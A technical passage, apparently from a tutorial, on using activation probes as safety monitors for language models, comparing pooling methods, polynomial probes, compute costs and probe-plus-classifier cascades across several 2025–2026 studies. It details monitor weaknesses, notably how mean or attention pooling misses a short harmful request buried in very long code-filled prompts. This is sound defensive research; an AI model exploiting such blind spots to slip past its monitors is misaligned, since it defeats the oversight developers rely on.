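| Plant a feature of known strength | Faults in the probe's code or training | The network stores the property more weakly or in another form |
| Train on more and more examples | Too little data, if accuracy levels off | Slow gains beyond the largest training set |
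| Try quadratic, kernel and MLP probes | Nonlinear forms that these probes can learn | More complicated forms |
| Relabel the property and test within subgroups | The wrong terms, for the labels tried | Terms that nobody thought of |
| Probe other layers and tokens | Storage at another single place | Information spread over several tokens |
| Test the model's behaviour | A model that solves the task while the probe fails | The model has the information but does not use it |

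To plant a feature, the researcher gives each stored activation a random label s of +1 or −1 and adds m·s·t to the activation, where t is a random direction of length one and m sets the feature's strength. The researcher then trains the probe to predict s, using the same procedure as before, and lowers m until the probe no longer detects the feature. In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 training examples, the trained probe would reach 60 per cent accuracy on a planted feature with m = 0.74, although the best possible probe would reach 77. If the probe reaches only 50 per cent on the real property, the researcher can rule out a linear feature of about that strength, but not a much weaker one.

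A planted linear feature doesn't test whether an MLP probe can find nonlinear ones. To test that, the researcher can plant two features with independent labels s₁ and s₂ and train the probe to predict their product. Neither test can detect activations taken from the wrong token, because the researcher adds the features after storing the activations. The researcher can catch that mistake by training a probe to predict something the right activation must contain, such as the identity of the current word.

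Richer probes can't prove that the information is absent. Belrose and colleagues note that, in the worst case, a network could store a property in encrypted form, which no practical probe could decode. Trying more layers, labels or probe families also raises the chance of an accidental success. Researchers should confirm any success from such a search on examples they didn't use in it.

Testing a model's behaviour can show that it has information a probe failed to find. Linear and MLP probes recovered almost none of the sequences from the smallest of Csordás and colleagues' recurrent networks, but the network could repeat nearly all of them from a single activation, so that activation must have contained the information. This inference is weaker for language models, because a model may reach the right answer through a related clue. The test should therefore include cases where the usual clues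 point to the wrong answer. If the model fails those cases, its behaviour is no evidence that the probe missed something.

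## Probes used as classifiers and monitors

A probe can also serve as a monitor, a classifier that scores a language model's activations while the model is in use and flags, for example, a deceptive answer or a request for help with a cyberattack. A good monitor misses few harmful inputs, raises few false alarms, needs few labelled examples and adds little computation per token. It doesn't matter whether the network or the probe works out the answer. In the XOR example, an MLP probe that multiplies a and b itself is as good a detector as a linear probe on a network that stores the product. Memorization is also harmless, as long as the monitor still works on inputs unlike its training examples.

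False alarms are a serious problem because harmful requests are rare. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. On datasets unlike the training data, the average AUROC was above 0.91. But when they set the threshold so that 1 per cent of low-stakes conversations raised a false alarm, their best probe detected only 43 per cent of the high-stakes ones. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, a monitor with these rates would catch 43 of the 100 harmful requests in a million and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 200 alarms would be correct. The best language-model classifier in the study detected 55 per cent at the same false-alarm rate, so nearly all its alarms would be false too.

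### From token scores to one decision

A language model produces an activation for every token, but a monitor usually has to classify a whole prompt. The simplest method is to score each token with a linear probe and average the scores. Suppose the 10 tokens of a harmful request score +4 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 20 tokens the mean is 1.5, so a monitor with a threshold of zero flags it. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens the mean is −0.95, so the monitor misses the same request.

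Taking the maximum score instead would catch the request in both prompts, but a single harmless token scoring above zero would then trigger a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so, the monitor raises a false alarm on about 1 per cent of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens and on nearly all of those with 900,000. A compromise is to average the scores within a sliding window and take the highest average.

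An attention probe learns which tokens to count. It seems to have first appeared in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues. In its basic form, it computes

score = Σⱼ aⱼ(v·hⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q·hᵢ)

The vector v scores each token, and the vector q determines how much weight each score gets. The probe is linear on a single token, because the weight is always 1, but nonlinear on several, because each token's weight depends on all the others. If q is zero, every token has the same weight and the probe outputs the mean score. If q is a large multiple of v, nearly all the weight goes to the highest-scoring token and the output is close to the maximum score.

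EleutherAI, an AI research group, tested attention probes on two small Gemma models. These probes can have several heads, each with its own q and v, and a learned preference for earlier or later tokens. On one group of text classification datasets, attention probes with eight heads were mostly more accurate than linear probes on the mean activation, while single-head probes had mixed results. On another group, linear probes on the last token beat those on the mean, and attention probes did not clearly beat the last-token probes. An attention probe with a strong enough preference for late tokens becomes a last-token probe, so expressiveness can't have been the obstacle. EleutherAI concludes that attention probes mostly perform about as well as whichever of the two linear probes suits the dataset.

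McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of pooling and also found modest differences among the best. Learned attention, the mean, and an average weighted by the tokens' own scores did best, and using only the last token did worst. They suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its tokens.

### Prompts much longer than the training examples

Pooling makes a much bigger difference on prompts far longer than those in the training data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built monitors to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and then tested them on long ones, in which they had placed a short request before, after or among large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. These are some of the error rates, in per cent:

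| Monitor | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, mean | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 |
| Attention within sliding windows | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 |
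| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 |

The false alarms here are on ordinary user traffic. The mean fails on long prompts, as in the example above, and attention can fail for a similar reason. If q·h is 7 higher for one crucial token than for every other token, that token gets 52 per cent of the weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only about 0.1 per cent in a prompt of 900,000. Computing the attention-weighted average within windows of ten tokens, and then taking the highest average, avoids this dilution. Training on long prompts also works, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

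Changing the pooling was not enough for the linear probe. With the highest moving average, it missed few long attacks but raised false alarms on 75 per cent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 11 per cent for the attention probe with sliding windows. Part of the attention probe's advantage may come from an MLP, because all the attention probes in this comparison first pass each activation through two layers of 100 hidden units. The table therefore shows the effect of pooling within each kind of probe more clearly than the difference between linear and attention probes.

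Any overall ranking depends on how heavily each kind of error is weighted. Kramár and colleagues combine the error rates into a weighted error in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks. By this measure, the linear probe with mean pooling scored 6.18 per cent, the attention probe with sliding windows 2.64, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.04. An earlier version of the measure gave missed attacks only a fifth as much weight. With thresholds chosen by that version, the plain attention probe scored 0.94 per cent and Flash 1.32, even though the probe missed 92 per cent of long attacks. Kramár and colleagues then raised the weight on missed attacks because the monitors were missing so many.

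### Polynomials that stop early

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, designed a monitor that adds expressiveness in stages. For a prompt with mean activation z, the score is a polynomial of degree 5:

score = w·z + c + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ(uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ

Here k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. For each degree k, the monitor computes 64 linear scores, raises them to the power k and sums the results using learned weights λ. Two squares are enough for the XOR example, because ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4.

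Training starts with an ordinary linear probe. The researchers then freeze it and train the degree-2 terms to improve its predictions, freeze those, and continue up to degree 5. As a result, one can cut the polynomial off at any degree and still use it as a monitor. When the researchers trained the whole polynomial at once, the shortened versions did not work reliably.

The monitor turns the score into a probability after each degree and stops once the probability is close enough to 0 or 1. Suppose it stops when the probability is below 10 or above 90 per cent. A prompt with a linear score of −4 has a probability of 2 per cent, so the monitor stops immediately. If the linear score is 0.5, the probability is 62 per cent, and the monitor goes on to the terms of degree 2. If these add 0.9, the probability rises to 80 per cent, and if the terms of degree 3 then add 1.2, it rises to 93 per cent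 and the monitor stops. With suitable stopping thresholds, this procedure often did about as well as the full polynomial while using, on average, not many more parameters per prompt than a linear probe.

The later terms can correct the linear probe's errors only when its score is inconclusive. If one misleading feature gives a harmless prompt a very high linear score, the monitor stops and raises a false alarm without computing the terms that might have prevented it.

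### What a monitor costs per token

The activations already exist when a monitor needs them, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic. Take Gemma-3-27B, a model with about 27 billion parameters and 5,376 coordinates per activation. Assume that every monitor scores every token, and that a language model uses each of its parameters in one multiplication and addition per token, which ignores the extra work of attention. The costs are then roughly:

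| Monitor | Multiply-adds per token | Share of the cost of running Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | 5,376 | 0.00002% |
| MLP with 257 hidden units | 1.4 million | 0.005% |
| Language-model classifier with 8 billion parameters | 8 billion | 30% |

In Oldfield and colleagues' experiments, the MLP is the same size as the full polynomial. It uses 257 times as much compute as the linear probe, but the separate language-model classifier uses about 5,800 times as much as the MLP. Saving compute is therefore a strong reason to prefer a probe to a language-model classifier, but a very weak reason to prefer a linear probe to a small MLP. Stopping a polynomial early also saves very little compared with the compute used to run the model.

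Attention pooling also takes little compute. Kramár and colleagues point out that the monitor can update its score with each new token without reprocessing earlier ones. It only has to keep two running sums per head, the numerator and denominator of the weighted average.

A monitor that uses less compute can also be more accurate. Oldfield and colleagues tested monitors on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, and reported F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts detected with the share of alarms that are correct. A linear probe on Gemma scored 86.9, compared with 86.6 for GPT-4o mini and 76.9 for Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. However, the researchers trained the probe on WildGuardMix and did not adapt the other two models, which gave the probe an advantage.

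McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on other datasets. Llama-3.3-70B did better than the probes on these datasets when prompted to classify the conversations. The probes overtook it only after further training on examples from the same sources as the test data, though adding just 32 such examples helped. Whether a probe outperforms a prompted language model may therefore depend largely on having labelled examples from the setting where the probe will run.

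Developers can also combine a probe with a language model in a cascade, in which the probe scores everything and passes only uncertain or suspicious cases to the language model. If 10 per cent of tokens go to the 8-billion-parameter classifier, the average computation falls from 8 billion to about 0.8 billion multiply-adds per token. Replacing the linear probe with the MLP would then save as much computation as it adds if it reduced the share of tokens passed on by 0.02 percentage points.

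*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade at Anthropic that screens exchanges for dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an earlier version, a small language model screened every exchange and passed about 10 per cent to a model roughly three times as expensive. If the larger model costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost was 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 units, and the small model accounted for 77 per cent of it. The new version replaces the small model with a linear probe, which costs almost nothing to run, and combines a probe with a separate classifier in the second stage.

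Eliminating the first stage's computation would reduce the system's total computation by a factor of about four. The paper reports a factor of eight, so the second stage must also have needed less computation. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges, compared with 0.38 per cent for the company's previous generation of classifiers.

Anthropic's probe has to make predictions while the model is still writing, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. An exchange labelled harmful may begin with a harmless paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over a sliding window during training and give more weight to the tokens that matter most for the label. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless without a large penalty.

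Cascades can also be more accurate than either part alone. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding a language model helped even when it was less accurate than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. Kramár and colleagues got the lowest error when the probe passed about 8 per cent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. One of their cascades had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error are wide.

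### When extra expressiveness pays

If a small MLP costs almost nothing, the choice between it and a linear probe depends on accuracy. These are Oldfield and colleagues' F1 scores on WildGuardMix. The validation prompts are a random part of the original training set, and the test prompts are a separate set:

| Model | Validation: linear | MLP | Polynomial | Test: linear | MLP | Polynomial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
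| Gemma-3-27B | 97.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 88.0 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.8 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.4 | 98.2 | 98.1 | 86.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.1 | 97.1 | 97.2 | 83.2 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

For Qwen, the polynomial probe beats the linear probe by almost 2 points on the validation prompts but by less than 0.1 on the test prompts. For gpt-oss, its advantage grows from 0.8 points on validation to 1.4 on test. With about 1,700 test prompts, differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be noise. Every probe scores 9 to 14 points lower on test than on validation, so the change of data affects scores far more than the choice of probe does.

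Oldfield and colleagues also tested the Gemma probes on ToxicChat, a set of user prompts with its own labelling rules, and the more expressive probes did no worse than the linear one on this new kind of data. The linear probe detected 79 per cent of the toxic prompts and raised false alarms on 12.5 per cent of the rest. The polynomial probe detected 82 per cent, with false alarms on 8 per cent, and an MLP detected 83 per cent, with false alarms on 10 per cent.

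The simplest probe can work best when there are few training examples. McKenzie and colleagues found that mean pooling did best on small training sets, and that learned attention needed more data to outperform it. Even linear probes can overfit, because in high dimensions they can fit thousands of random labels.

Nonlinear probes also vary more from one training run to another. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points. For the linear probe with mean pooling, the median run's weighted error was only 0.3 points above the best run's. For one of the attention designs, the gap was 5.4 points, and choosing a run by its validation error closed only 3.1 points of it. Someone who trains a single nonlinear probe may therefore get a monitor that performs much worse than the published ones.

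A poorly trained linear probe can make more expressive probes look more useful than they are. Kramár and colleagues also ran their probes on public datasets with Gemma-2-9B and compared them with the logistic regression scores from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* On questions about everyday morality, their attention probe had an AUROC of 0.94 and logistic regression had 0.83, while on identifying political news both reached 0.98. On a dataset about virtue ethics, their own linear probe reached only 0.67, while logistic regression, which is also linear, reached 0.99.

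They attribute this failure to training settings that they had tuned for much larger probes, which may also have hurt the linear probes in their Gemini comparison. EleutherAI had a milder version of this problem. Its eight-head attention probes always beat linear probes on the mean activation when it trained both with the same optimizer, but won most, not all, of the comparisons when it trained the linear probes with a more suitable optimizer.

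As on the language tasks, a nonlinear probe is most likely to help when the network has not already combined the features that determine the label. Lee and Kondor's test for requests that a model had handled wrongly is an example. A developer can check whether a nonlinear probe helps by comparing a well-tuned linear probe with a small MLP on data from the intended setting.

### Are linear monitors easier to inspect?

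Another argument for linear monitors is that their errors are easier to inspect. When a linear probe averages token scores, each token adds its own separate amount to the result, so a developer can see which tokens contributed most to a false alarm.

This advantage depends more on the pooling than on the probe. An MLP that scores each token separately before averaging gives the same kind of breakdown, while an MLP applied to the mean activation does not. Attention probes can also be inspected. McKenzie and colleagues displayed each token's score and weight for a message that mentioned a jammer. "Jammer" had a high score, but most of the weight went to "research" and "purposes", so the probe classified the message as low-stakes.

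Token scores can also mislead, because the activation at each word depends on the words before it. Changing the text tests a word's effect more directly, and it works for any classifier. McKenzie and colleagues' probe gave a false alarm on a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors". When they deleted "emergency", the false alarm disappeared.

Reading the misclassified prompts can sometimes explain a monitor's errors without any need to inspect its weights. Only 44 per cent of the polynomial monitor's alarms on ToxicChat were correct. Among the false alarms, Oldfield and colleagues found a request to see other users' prompts, which ToxicChat labels as harmless. Their MLP monitor had flagged it too. They concluded that the monitors had learned the labelling rules of their training data, which differ from ToxicChat's.

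The weights are hard to interpret in both linear and polynomial monitors. Oldfield and colleagues can calculate exactly how much each pair of coordinates adds to the polynomial's score, but there are more than 14 million pairs, and they acknowledge that the result is not easy for people to read. For one plainly harmful prompt, the score up to degree 2 was 18.11, and the most influential pairs added about 0.005 each. A linear probe has only 5,376 contributions to examine, but its individual coordinates have no obvious meaning either.

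A linear probe has a fixed direction, which makes it convenient for editing activations and also easier to correct than an MLP. A developer who suspects that a linear monitor reacts to any mention of computer security could train a second linear probe for that topic, compare the two directions and remove the overlap. With an MLP, the developer would have to check the effect of such a repair across many prompts. But finding the cause of an error may be just as hard with a linear monitor. To test this, researchers could give developers false alarms from both kinds of monitor and compare how many causes they identify correctly.
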